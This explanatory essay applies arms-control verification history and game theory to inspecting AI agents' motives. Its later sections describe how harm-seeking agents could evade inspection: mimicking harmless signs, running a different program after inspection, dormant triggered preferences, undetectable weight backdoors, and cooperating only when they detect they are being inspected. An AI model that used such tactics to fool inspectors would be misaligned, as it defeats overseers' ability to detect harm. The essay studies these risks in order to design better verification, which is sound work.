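Iraq is the closest of Coe and Vaynman's test cases to identifying a harm-seeker, because American officials treated its refusal to open up to inspectors as evidence of guilt. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and set up an inspection body, UNSCOM, to help verify that it had. Iraq secretly destroyed most of what it hadn't declared, along with records that could have proved the destruction. It continued to obstruct inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end weapons programmes that no longer existed.

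Spying from outside could not have established whether Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, because Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Inspectors needed access to almost any site, but that access could also endanger Saddam Hussein, because the United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him. The Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes, also protected Saddam, so inspectors who investigated it would learn how to get past his guards. Inspecting his palaces posed a similar problem, because they were big enough to hide weapons work and he lived in them. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

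Captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing whether inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites important to the regime's security. Some American intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might be protecting the regime rather than weapons, but senior officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

Other scholars explain Iraq's secrecy differently. The book chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which draws on captured Iraqi records, finds that Iraqi leaders doubted the United States would ever lift sanctions. They expected new admissions to bring more punishment, so they admitted only what they thought inspectors already knew. When Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995 and could have revealed everything, Iraq hid boxes of weapons documents on the defector's chicken farm and led inspectors to them. This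 was a real attempt at disclosure, but it convinced Western analysts that Iraq was even better at deception than they had thought. On this account, fear for the regime's security helps explain Iraq's secrecy mainly from the later 1990s. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that the leadership had trouble controlling its subordinates.

These explanations can all be partly true, and in each of them Iraq had reasons for secrecy unrelated to current weapons. But according to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so American officials were partly right about its intentions even though they were wrong about the weapons.

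### Britain's empty cupboard

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription could turn civilians into soldiers, so verifying limits on air forces or armies would have required inspectors.

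Inspection could have worked, because the Allies had already used it to enforce the disarmament of Germany. Britain resisted it because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty believed that the country's safety depended on keeping this secret. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain also worried about inspection by France, which it had promised to help protect against a German attack, because France would have seen that the promise was worth little. The United States similarly feared what Japan might learn about American defences in the Philippines.

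A 1951 CIA estimate described the same problem. More thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would reveal more American secrets. In 1964 the United States publicly proposed a freeze on nuclear missiles and bombers, with inspections on each side's territory. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that American officials didn't want them on American territory either.

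The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman show that governments in all three worried about exposure, but not how many more agreements they would have reached without that worry, so the tradeoff may have caused only part of this spending.

### When harmless agents also refuse

Under the unravelling argument, an agent's silence is a sign of harmful motives only if disclosure would do the agent little harm. Exposure can do it great harm, even if the inspection itself is free.

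Suppose 10 agents in 100 are harm-seekers and all 10 refuse inspection. If every harmless agent agrees to it, a refusal proves that an agent is a harm-seeker. But if a third of the harmless agents refuse because they fear exposure, 30 of the 40 refusals come from harmless agents. A refusal then raises the chance that an agent is a harm-seeker from 10 to only 25 per cent, and a target that attacked every agent that refused would attack three harmless agents for each harm-seeker.

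The harmless agents that refuse inspection are likely to be the weakest, because they have the most to lose from exposure. A rule that punishes refusal would hurt them most. As more of them refuse, refusal looks less suspicious, which makes it easier for harm-seekers to refuse too.

### From weapons to AI

Researchers have begun to apply the tradeoff to AI, though mostly to agreements between states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists it first among the challenges of verifying such agreements. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a hypothetical deal requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. A monitor checking chips, network traffic and workloads could also learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and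 how a leading laboratory organises its training.

Better monitoring technology can make agreement less likely. Daley points out that the analysis used to detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records, and that an adversary can store those records until it has better tools. The inspected state therefore restricts what it provides. This leaves more doubt about compliance, so the other side demands more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying.

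In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in frontier AI development and finds that cooperation can last only if the burden of the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout doesn't exceed either country's gain from cooperating. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret project can catch up with the paused frontier sooner, leaving less time to respond. If exposure counts as part of the monitoring burden, a pause that was worthwhile at first may not remain so.

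Inspecting an AI agent's motives could expose much more than inspecting a data centre. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the tradeoff between detection and exposure is worst when other secrets sit in the same place as the thing under inspection, as they did in Saddam Hussein's palaces. A neural network is an extreme case, because the same weights produce its preferences, its bargaining limits and its mistakes. An inspector can count chips without seeing a model, but examining the model's weights gives access to all three.

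### Why exposure may cost less than it seems

States have accepted inspection when it threatened them less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors verifying a proposed treaty banning intermediate-range missiles should be able to go anywhere at any time. Officials mocked this as the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. They eventually decided that it was too dangerous for the United States. Verification was also difficult partly because a Soviet plant made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, and the similar SS-25, which it would allow. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could tell the two apart without revealing the SS-25's technical details.

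Soviet leaders concluded that inspections would embarrass their generals more than weaken their forces. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987, with some of the most intrusive inspections they ever accepted. Better observation from outside can also remove the need for inspectors. Satellites made the SALT I agreement of 1972 possible. It resembled the failed freeze of 1964 but limited missile launchers, because satellites could count launchers but not missiles. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) hopes that new tools will likewise make AI agreements credible without exposing secrets.

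Exposure also does little harm if the attacker would have found the weakness anyway. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the harm depends on the difference between fighting an open B and fighting a closed one, and a capable enough attacker may do equally well against both. Computer security experts have long warned against relying on secret designs. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) describes the idea that hiding how a system works is an adequate defence as a well-established fallacy. An agent that relies on hiding a flaw is in much the same position as Britain with its empty cupboard. It would usually do better to repair the flaw, and would then have less to fear from inspection.

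This reply works better for some secrets than for others. Cryptographers publish their methods but keep their keys private, and the most an agent would concede is more like a key. Exposing it gives no one a flaw to repair, and an adversary that learns it can use it in every later negotiation until the agent's preferences or circumstances change.

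## The case that harm-seekers can pass as harmless

A target may benefit from exposing its own weaknesses if it gets a reliable warning in return. But the warning is reliable only if harm-seekers look different from harmless agents, and inspection tends to remove the harm-seekers that look different, leaving those that pass as harmless.

Suppose 1,000 harm-seekers face the same inspection, which catches 95 per cent of the 900 who are careless and 10 per cent of the 100 who are careful. The first round catches 865 of them. Two thirds of the 135 that remain are careful, so even if none of them learned anything from the first round, a second round with the same methods would catch only 38 per cent of them. A third round would catch about 12 per cent of the rest.

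Removing 865 harm-seekers is still valuable. But the harm-seekers that pass become a bigger problem if they multiply, which could happen if owners copy the agents that passed or developers retrain the ones that failed until they pass too. Retraining might remove the harmful motive or only the sign that revealed it, and the pass rate rises either way.

A harm-seeker can pass as harmless for three reasons. It may show the same signs as a harmless agent. Its owner may submit one program for inspection and run another. Or its harmful preference may depend on circumstances that don't arise during the inspection, which can happen without any deception.

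### Frank's recognisable conscience

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) works out how far honest people can protect themselves when cheats might look just like them. He starts with blushing. A blush can embarrass someone by giving away a lie, but a reputation as a blusher is a great advantage where people need trust. A conscience that others can recognise is therefore worth having, because it brings deals that nobody would offer to a known cheat.

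An exercise in *Explaining Tastes*, a teaching guide to a chapter of Frank's textbook, gives a numerical example of the argument. Two cooperators who work together get 6 each, and two defectors get 4 each. If a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 8. Whichever type earns more on average becomes more common. For a fee of 1, a cooperator can buy goggles that distinguish cooperators from defectors.

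If *r* is the share of cooperators in the population, the outcome depends as follows on what they can see.

| What cooperators can see | Cooperator's average payoff | Defector's average payoff | Long-run population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types are obvious | 6 | 4 | All cooperators |
| Types look identical | 6*r* | 4 + 4*r* | All defectors |
| Goggles cost 1, *r* below 5/6 | 5 (they buy) | 4 | Cooperators increase |
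| Goggles cost 1, *r* above 5/6 | 6*r* (they don't buy) | 4 + 4*r* | Cooperators decrease |

In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank imagines every defector born with a letter D on the forehead. When types are this obvious, cooperators deal only with each other and defectors die out. If the two types look identical, a defector always earns more than a cooperator, so cooperators die out and everyone ends up with a payoff of 4.

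With the goggles, the population settles at five sixths cooperators. Below that share, defectors are common enough that cooperators buy the goggles, which leaves defectors to deal only with each other. Above it, cooperators don't buy them, so defectors can mix freely, earn more than 7 and recover their numbers. Alice and Bobble were in a similar position, since her inspections made theft rare, and inspecting was then hardly worth the fee. In Frank's model, though, people belong to lasting types rather than choosing each time whether to cheat, and the dishonest type survives because honest people stop checking when it is rare.

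With these payoffs, the share of defectors is the fee for the goggles divided by 6, so halving the fee halves the share. But if the goggles cost more than 2, cooperators who buy them earn less than defectors earn with each other, and cooperation collapses. It also collapses if defectors earn enough with each other, as in a variant of the exercise where two defectors get 5.5 each, more than the 5 a cooperator has left after paying for goggles.

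In this model, the goggles are always right, but better mimicry raises the fee a cooperator pays for them. If mimicry improves faster than inspection gets cheaper, the population moves towards the row of the table where types look identical.

Frank was writing about people, and his defectors are selfish rather than spiteful. Among AI agents, the nearest equivalent of reproduction is owners copying and deploying the agents that earn the most. A harm-seeker that gave up income to hurt others would therefore spread more slowly than a cheat. But it would need the same disguise, and it could also get in wherever targets had stopped checking for cheats.

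Some experimental evidence counts against Frank's optimism. In *Altruists with Green Beards*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) found that people could predict better than chance who would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, as Frank's argument requires, but that selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators. If that pattern held outside the laboratory, selection would favour the selfish even though others could partly recognise them. Frank disputed the conclusion, but the experiment suggests that an inspection can be informative and still not accurate enough for harmless agents to do better than harm-seekers.

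### When deception evolves too

Frank's model takes the effort needed to recognise a cheat as given. In reality, the signs and the ability to fake them would both change over time. The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson made this objection to the whole literature on the evolution of preferences: "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible". The signals that reveal feelings, such as a tightening of the lips, are products of evolution.

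In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) addressed the challenge with a model in which preferences evolve together with the ability to hide them. Each agent has a utility function, which can be anything, and a level of cognitive sophistication. Agents are matched at random to play a game, and higher sophistication means a larger deduction from an agent's material payoff. The types with the highest payoffs after this deduction become more common. An agent's preferences affect how common its type becomes only through what the agent does and how others respond.

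In the model, when agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees its victim's preferences perfectly and can make the victim believe anything about what it will do. The victim then does whatever is best given that false belief. If the deception fails, or if the two agents have the same level, each sees the other's preferences and they play an ordinary equilibrium.

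Heller and Mohlin prove that in such a world, for almost all games, the only stable outcomes are efficient ones, in which everybody takes the action that maximizes total material payoffs. Everyone also has the lowest level of sophistication, because more would lower their payoff without bringing any advantage, so the population doesn't fill up with deceivers, though one might expect it to. An inefficient population isn't stable because newcomers can invade it by behaving like everybody else towards the existing members while cooperating better with each other.

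The catch is that an efficient outcome may not be stable either. It is stable only if the most an agent could gain by deviating from it is no more than the "effective cost of deception", meaning the cost of a higher level divided by its chance of deceiving an agent of the lowest level, taken at whichever level makes this ratio smallest. (The result also requires that agents have some way of punishing each other, as they do in most economic games.)

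With Frank's payoffs, each agent gets 6 when everyone cooperates, and an agent that cheats a cooperator gets 8, so cheating gains it 2. Suppose the only useful higher level reduces the payoff by 1.

- If it deceives cooperators 40 per cent of the time, the effective cost is 2.5. A deceiver averages 6.8 before costs and 5.8 after them, which is less than honest agents get, so deceivers can't spread.
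- If it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the effective cost is 1.25. A deceiver averages 6.6 after costs, and universal cooperation breaks down.

Different levels of deception can coexist permanently in some special games, including zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and a higher level always deceives a lower one. Suppose also that 30 per cent of agents are at level 1, 30 per cent at level 2 and 40 per cent at level 3, and that the skill each level requires reduces an agent's payoff by 0, 0.6 and 1.3 respectively. Level 1 agents lose to the 70 per cent above them and average −0.7. Level 2 agents beat 30 per cent and lose to 40 per cent, so they average −0.1 before the deduction and −0.7 after it. Level 3 agents beat 60 per cent, so they average 0.6 before the deduction and −0.7 after it. More skilled deceivers win more often, but the deduction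 cancels their gain. No agent gains by changing level, as long as the deduction for a fourth level is large enough.

If this carries over to AI, permanent populations of deceivers are more likely where owners select agents for beating one another than where they select them for what they produce together. Macé and colleagues expect selection for beating others to favour spite too, so the conditions that produce harm-seekers may also make them good at appearing harmless.

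The rest of the model is less reassuring if deception takes AI agents few extra resources. Heller and Mohlin argue that it takes substantial resources because brain tissue uses a lot of energy and learning to deceive takes time away from learning other things. Neither reason applies well to software. An AI model's ability to predict what an inspector will conclude may come with the general ability that customers pay for, and developers pay to train the model once, however many copies they run. Deception could then require almost no extra resources, in which case hardly any cooperative outcome would be stable unless agents gained nothing by cheating.

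Selection may also be too slow to help. In the model, an agent that loses more by disguising itself than it gains eventually disappears. But a harm-seeker might willingly accept that loss, and it may want only one successful attack.

In the model, however, an agent can deceive only agents of a lower level, and the main results still hold if it occasionally deceives one of its own level or above. A weak target that inspected a strong harm-seeker could be deceived, but it could ask a more capable agent to inspect it instead. Heller and Mohlin assume that the ability to deceive and the ability to detect deception are the same trait. An AI agent could be better at one than the other, since an inspector can have tools, time and copies of the weights that the agent under inspection does not.

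### False beards

The problem of copied signs is familiar to biologists from greenbeard genes. A greenbeard gene, or a set of genes inherited together, gives its carriers a visible sign, the ability to recognise the sign in others, and a tendency to help whoever has it. The name comes from a thought experiment about a gene that makes people grow green beards and be kind to others with green beards. Greenbeards are vulnerable to false beards, mutants that keep the sign but lose the kindness. Selection favours these mutants because they receive help without giving any. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* gives this vulnerability as one of the main reasons biologists have thought greenbeards rare. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* raises the same objection to accounts of human cooperation that rely on emotional markers, such as the blush in Frank's account.

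When food runs out, single cells of the soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* gather into a structure in which about 80 per cent become spores and the rest die forming a stalk that helps the spores to spread. One gene produces a signal protein on the cell surface, and a neighbouring gene produces its receptor. In *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024) mixed normal cells with an equal number of mutants that kept the signal but lacked the receptor. The mutants largely stayed out of the stalk. They produced more than seven times as many spores as they did on their own, while the normal cells' output fell by 24 per cent.

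This kind of mimicry had two limits. The mutants could exploit only partners with the same version of the signal, so a disguise that works on one population may be useless against another. Also, fewer than 3 per cent of the mutants formed spores when they developed alone. They needed honest partners to develop properly, so they could never have replaced those partners completely. An AI harm-seeker may be able to work without the agents it deceives, so this second limit may not apply to it.

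Targets might learn from the amoeba to vary the signs they look for. They should also prefer signs that an agent can't show without having the property behind them. The amoeba's signal and helpfulness depend on separate genes, so a mutation can remove one without the other. An agent can just as easily be polite or declare a commitment to peace without having a harmless motive. Reading the motive directly from the agent's internals would be better, as long as the inspector is reading the motive itself and not another sign that usually goes with it.

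### The wrong program

Even a perfect reading of an agent's motives doesn't help if a different agent acts later. An owner could submit a harmless program for inspection and then run another. The owner could also submit the right model and later give it other instructions, memories or tools, or connect it to a second agent that does the harm. Even with her sandbox, Alice relied on Bobble to run the same code afterwards.

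A secure way to establish which program is running would help with this problem even if nobody could interpret the program. More skill in interpreting neural networks doesn't help, because the problem has little to do with psychology. The harm-seeker in such a case may also be the owner, since a spiteful owner can do a great deal of damage with an agent that has no spite.

### A preference that nothing has triggered

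The "grim trigger" case is more troubling than either fraud or imitation. In this case, agents cooperate throughout training because each would punish a defector forever. An inspector sees only cooperation, and the record is genuine because the agents aren't hiding anything. An agent might be willing to punish harshly because it calculates that the threat is useful or because it wants wrongdoers to suffer, but its motive has never affected what it did.

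Macé and colleagues suggest that training might even be more likely to produce an intrinsic wish to punish than a strategy of working out each time how much punishment is worth inflicting, because the wish could be simpler for a model to learn.

Heller and Mohlin's proof that an efficient outcome can be stable contains an example of this, although they don't present it as one. They construct a population whose members get more satisfaction from punishing an agent that doesn't cooperate than from cooperating. Since nobody gives them cause to punish, they cooperate with everyone. These agents are close to vengeful by the usual definition, and their readiness to punish helps keep the peace.

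A target therefore can't treat every hidden willingness to punish as a danger. Developers want agents to be capable of deterrence, and Macé and colleagues list distinguishing proper punishment from spite among the difficult problems a good test would have to solve. Friedman and Singh (2008) found two possible long-run outcomes in a model of vengeance. In one, only non-vengeful types survive and nobody gains from dealing with anyone else. In the other, vengeful and non-vengeful types both survive and both gain. A taste for revenge deters others only if they know about it, so inspection could help vengeful agents persist.

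Access to the weights should help inspectors detect dormant preferences. Inspectors could also search for inputs that provoke conflict, which Macé and colleagues propose as part of training. But the search has to include the circumstances that trigger the preference. An agent that is vengeful only towards those who break a certain kind of promise will look harmless in every test in which everyone keeps their word.

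### Hidden behaviour in the weights

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a network can have hidden behaviours that nobody can feasibly find, even with full access to its weights. So a target that distrusts whoever trained an agent can't treat a clean inspection of the weights as proof that the agent is safe.

We can infer much less from the result about harmful motives that arise in training without a designer. It applies to a trainer who sets out to hide a relation between inputs and outputs, rather than a motive, in a restricted class of networks. When spite develops by accident, nobody has arranged for it to be undetectable. It might leave obvious traces, or it might be so spread out among other things the network has learned that inspectors miss it, and only work on real models can show which. To hide a motive, an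 agent would need not only an incentive but also the ability to rearrange its own internals or influence its training.

### What a disguise costs

A mimic has to look harmless repeatedly. If that requires predicting what each inspector will look for, behaving consistently across many tests and avoiding leaving traces of the effort, the mimic has less capacity for everything else. Inspectors can increase the effort required by changing their tests and comparing results between copies. As with Heller and Mohlin's deceivers, this effort can make disguise unattractive even when it is possible, at least to an agent that cares how much effort it uses. But the effort may not remain a deterrent as agents become more capable.

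A harm-seeker that passes as harmless also gives up the harm it could do in the meantime. Suppose it can carry out an attack worth 40 to it today or wait ten periods for one worth 100, and it values harm 5 per cent less for each period it has to wait. Without inspections, the later attack is worth about 60 today, so it waits. If inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of catching it in each period, the later attack is worth only about 36, and it does better to attack now. Repeated inspection can therefore lead impatient harm-seekers to reveal themselves early, even if each inspection is weak, though the early attack still harms its victims. A very patient agent, which values harm only 1 per cent less for each period of waiting, would value the later attack at about 54 and wait despite the inspections.

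While it waits, a mimic has to behave like a harmless agent, which makes it useful. Alice gains $25,000 from every honest deal and loses $100,000 in a theft, so an AI that completes four honest deals before it robs her leaves her no worse off. Larger losses take more honest deals to offset, and a $10 million loss would take 400.

Delay itself may protect targets. They can repair their weaknesses and wait for better inspection tools, and the agent's owner may retrain or replace it before it finds a good moment to do harm. But delay can also help the mimic if its good record earns it more access and trust. Kydd's model suggests that a target can give a mimic less reason to wait by keeping the stakes constant.

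A vengeful agent that nobody has yet wronged needs no disguise and has no wish to harm that it must hold back, so it can stay as it is indefinitely. Delay protects those around it only until somebody provokes it.

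## The case for revealing motives while hiding weaknesses

Inspection would be much less risky for an agent if it could prove that it means no harm without showing where it is weak. Agents can be partly open, so it matters which parts of their private information they can reveal separately.

Information about an agent falls roughly into motives (such as a spite weight), strength (how well the agent would do in a fight) and vulnerabilities (specific flaws an attacker could use). A target looking for harm-seekers mainly needs to know about motives. Two agents dividing a resource also need to know about strength, because it determines what each would get from fighting. Neither purpose requires a list of vulnerabilities.

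The parts overlap, though. Proof that a well-armed agent would lose a fight suggests that it has a flaw somewhere. Even harmless motives can be a weakness, since an agent that proves it would never retaliate also proves that others can attack it safely. It would do better to prove that it harms only those who attack it, but an inspector may find it hard to tell this from vengefulness.

### Commitment before disclosure

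Sometimes an agent can't show one part without the others. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and any inspectors assessing its army would learn which.

Suppose the territory is worth 100 and fighting costs each side 10. A strong Country 2 would win 60 per cent of the time and a weak one 30 per cent. War is therefore worth 50 to a strong Country 2 and 20 to a weak one. If Country 1 thinks the chance that it faces a strong army is below 60 per cent, it does best to offer 20. A weak Country 2 would accept, but a strong one would refuse and fight, which would leave Country 1 with 30.

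Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, and Country 1 would then offer it 50. But Country 1 would also learn where to make a sneak attack that would gain it 5 and make Country 2 lose 15. Country 2 would end up with 35, so it prefers war. Without inspectors, Country 1 doesn't risk a sneak attack, because it would lose 10 if it attacked the wrong place.

Conditional disclosure, or revealing information only in return for a binding commitment about how it will be used, solves the problem. Country 2 reveals everything if and only if Country 1 first commits to give 60 to Country 2 if it is strong and to leave the weak point alone. Each side then gets 10 more than it would from war. Country 1 still learns where the weak point is but can't exploit it.

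DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version of this result. Each agent submits a "device", a rule that it can't later change and that takes the other agents' devices into account. The device decides whom to give its owner's private information to, and what action to take. In the equilibrium they construct, it works as follows:

1. It reveals the information only to agents that have submitted the prescribed device.
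2. If everyone has submitted it, everyone carries out an agreed plan based on what they have learned.
3. If one agent has submitted something else, the others share information among themselves but not with that agent, and punish it as severely as they can.

The plan must give every agent at least as much as it could expect under the punishment, so that no agent gains by switching to another device. Any feasible plan that meets this condition can therefore be an equilibrium, including efficient plans, where no agent can be made better off without making another worse off. The plan depends on Country 2's true strength, so a weak Country 2 can't claim the 60 meant for a strong one.

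The proof assumes that agents can't disclose false information, can't break their commitments, and start with the same beliefs about how likely each type of agent is. They also need a source of randomness that they all trust. The theorem shows that an efficient equilibrium exists, but agents still have to agree on which plan to follow. In the later version, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton call the framework an idealised standard, because neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and ability to commit that it requires.

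If Country 2 could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, it wouldn't need conditional disclosure. Strong countries would freely prove their strength, and unravelling would identify the weak ones. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents may often be unable to reveal one without the other, for example if disclosure means handing over all the parameters of a neural network that has no cleanly separated modules.

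Separate disclosure is also risky because a selection of true facts can be manipulative. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player judges each option by its worst outcome. The other player truthfully reveals what it would do after one option, making that option look safer and raising its own payoff from 2 to 3. A harm-seeker might similarly prove several reassuring facts about its motives and leave out the one that matters, so a target should choose the questions itself.

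### Agents that don't want the bargain

The theorem also applies to harm-seekers, since their payoffs can include spite or a love of fighting. But an efficient outcome need not be peaceful. Suppose Country 1 gains 25 from war itself, more than the 20 that the two sides together lose by fighting. Then no division satisfies both, as in the earlier bargain. War is already efficient, and a commitment to peace offers Country 1 nothing it wants.

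With moderate spite, a bargain is still possible. If Country 1 has a spite weight of 1, it prefers any share above 42.5 to war with a strong Country 2, which would accept a split giving Country 1 as much as 57.5. But secrecy protects Country 2 less than before. Country 1 now gains 20 if it attacks the right place and loses 10 if it attacks the wrong one, so it gains on average by guessing. This is true whenever its spite weight is above one third.

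Spite also makes commitments harder to enforce. Suppose the agreement leaves a sneak attack possible, but Country 1 loses a deposit of 20 if it attacks. That deters a self-interested country, which would gain only 5 from the attack, but a country with a spite weight of 2 values the attack at 35 and would give up the deposit. When the other party may be a harm-seeker, it is therefore safer to make an attack impossible than to penalize it.

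DiGiovanni and Clifton also write a device as a computer program, and their program has a small gap of this kind. To avoid an endless loop of programs checking one another, it discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Another agent can gain at most *u*(1/(1 − ε)² − 1) by exploiting this, where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. If ε is 1 per cent, the limit is about 2 per cent of *u*. The exploited agent may lose much more than the other gains, though.

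Conditional disclosure still helps against an agent that refuses every bargain, because the agent learns nothing about the target's weaknesses. Its refusal also becomes stronger evidence of harmful motives. In the earlier example, 10 harm-seekers and 30 of 90 harmless agents refused inspection, so an agent that refused had a 25 per cent chance of being a harm-seeker. If safer terms persuaded all but 3 of the harmless agents to accept, that chance would rise to 77 per cent.

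A harm-seeker that accepts the agreement is less dangerous too, as long as the commitment holds, because it can't carry out the attacks the agreement rules out. The target is then safe from those attacks without knowing the harm-seeker's motives. In every other situation, the target still needs proof of motive. The theorem assumes that agents can provide this proof but doesn't specify how.

### Copies that inspect copies

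In practice, an agent has to show its code to prove what its device will do, but the code may contain the secrets the device is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that the other side could read those secrets without disclosing its own. They suggest separating the code for an agent's strategy from the code for its private information, or having copies of the agents inspect each other.

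In the second proposal, each agent puts a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code but can't act outside the box. They report back only what the devices have decided to do and disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything another agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. The agents don't have to trust a mediator's judgement, because the box only enforces security. An inspection for harmful motives could then produce a single answer, such as whether an agent's spite weight is below some limit.

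*NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for inventors, who can't sell a secret idea without describing it and can't make a buyer forget it afterwards. AI agents negotiate for both sides inside a trusted execution environment, hardware designed to keep a program's data private while it runs. If the environment is fully secure, neither side learns more than the final output reveals. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes how such a system releases the invention and the payment together if there is a deal, and deletes the negotiation data if there isn't. Because real hardware isn't perfectly secure, the design spreads the secret across several independent providers so that breaking into one isn't enough to reveal it.

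Even a perfect box can leak information through its answers. Suppose the box reveals only whether a target would accept a particular offer, and the least the target would accept is a whole number from 0 to 99. An adversary that halves the remaining range each time can find that number in at most seven questions. The box must therefore limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers.

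A box also doesn't stop an agent from behaving well only while others inspect it. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program deals with a version of this problem by hiding from each program how deep it is in a chain of simulations, since a program that knew could cooperate when simulated and defect in reality. A capable AI agent might find other clues that it is in a box. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that approaches based on reading code have problems when nobody can inspect all the code, or when somebody changes it after inspection.

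The copies must also understand each other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that agents from different developers may be unable to verify each other's devices unless the developers coordinate.

### How much agents need to see

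In Duclaux and colleagues' framework, a designer chooses what each program learns about its opponent and can let one side learn more than the other. Their experiments tested how much information two equally informed programs need before they cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program scored 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 3 and the other scored -1.

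The experiments used eight programs. Some always took the same action, while others simulated their opponents or searched for proofs about them. Each program had a probability for each possible opponent, based on similarities in either the programs' behavior or their source code. It added up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with if it knew their identity, and cooperated if the total reached a set level called its caution. Duclaux and colleagues tried nine levels of caution and 101 levels of transparency, measured as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed. They then simulated populations that started as random mixtures of the programs, with higher-earning programs becoming more common.

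Full cooperation appeared suddenly. With caution at 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium at 47 per cent transparency was mutual defection. At 48 per cent a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was 14 per cent for information about behaviour and 7 per cent for information about code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. (Some outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.)

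Agents may therefore be able to hide a lot and still cooperate, but a designer who hides slightly too much could lose all the cooperation at once. The experiments don't show which facts are safe to hide, because their measure of transparency includes any information that helps identify a program, whether about motives or vulnerabilities. A real target also wouldn't have a complete list of the programs it might face.

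None of the programs valued harm, but one behaved like an agent with spite towards a specific group. It cooperated with every program except one that cooperates only after proving that its opponent will. Under full transparency, the program it singled out defected in return. When Duclaux and colleagues added this selective defector and a similar one to the eight programs, the share of populations reaching full cooperation fell from 100 to 97.5 per cent.

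### Where AI motives fit among weapons

Arms control offers evidence about when inspectors can learn one thing without learning too much else. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 weapons technologies, which make 29 cases because some changed over time and are counted more than once. It classifies each case by distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and so how much else an inspection might reveal.

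| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles from 1970; few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft; agreements relied on outside intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology; states could accept intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and modern space technology; almost no agreements |

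Anti-satellite weapons combine the two problems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so outside observation wasn't enough to verify a ban. But American officials feared that inspections would reveal other military secrets. Nuclear plants can also serve both peaceful and military purposes, but inspecting them reveals little about the rest of a country's military.

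Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. AI motives seem to have much the same two properties. They are hard to distinguish as long as harm-seekers can pass as harmless, and highly integrated as long as the only way to read an agent's motives is to examine all its weights.

The inspection method could change this. A secure tool that reported only an agent's spite weight would reveal little else, like the X-ray sensor that distinguished Soviet missiles at the factory gate. The motives would then have low integration for inspection purposes, even though the network that produces them has many uses. Whether such a tool is possible depends on how reliably anyone can identify harmful motives inside a model. If the tool often made mistakes, inspectors would ask for wider access and the exposure problem would return.

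A technology's place in the table can also change. In 1964, long-range missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change helped make missile agreements possible, independently of the improvements in satellites that Coe and Vaynman emphasise. Developers might similarly make motives easier to inspect by designing agents whose preferences are separate from their abilities, if such agents could still compete.

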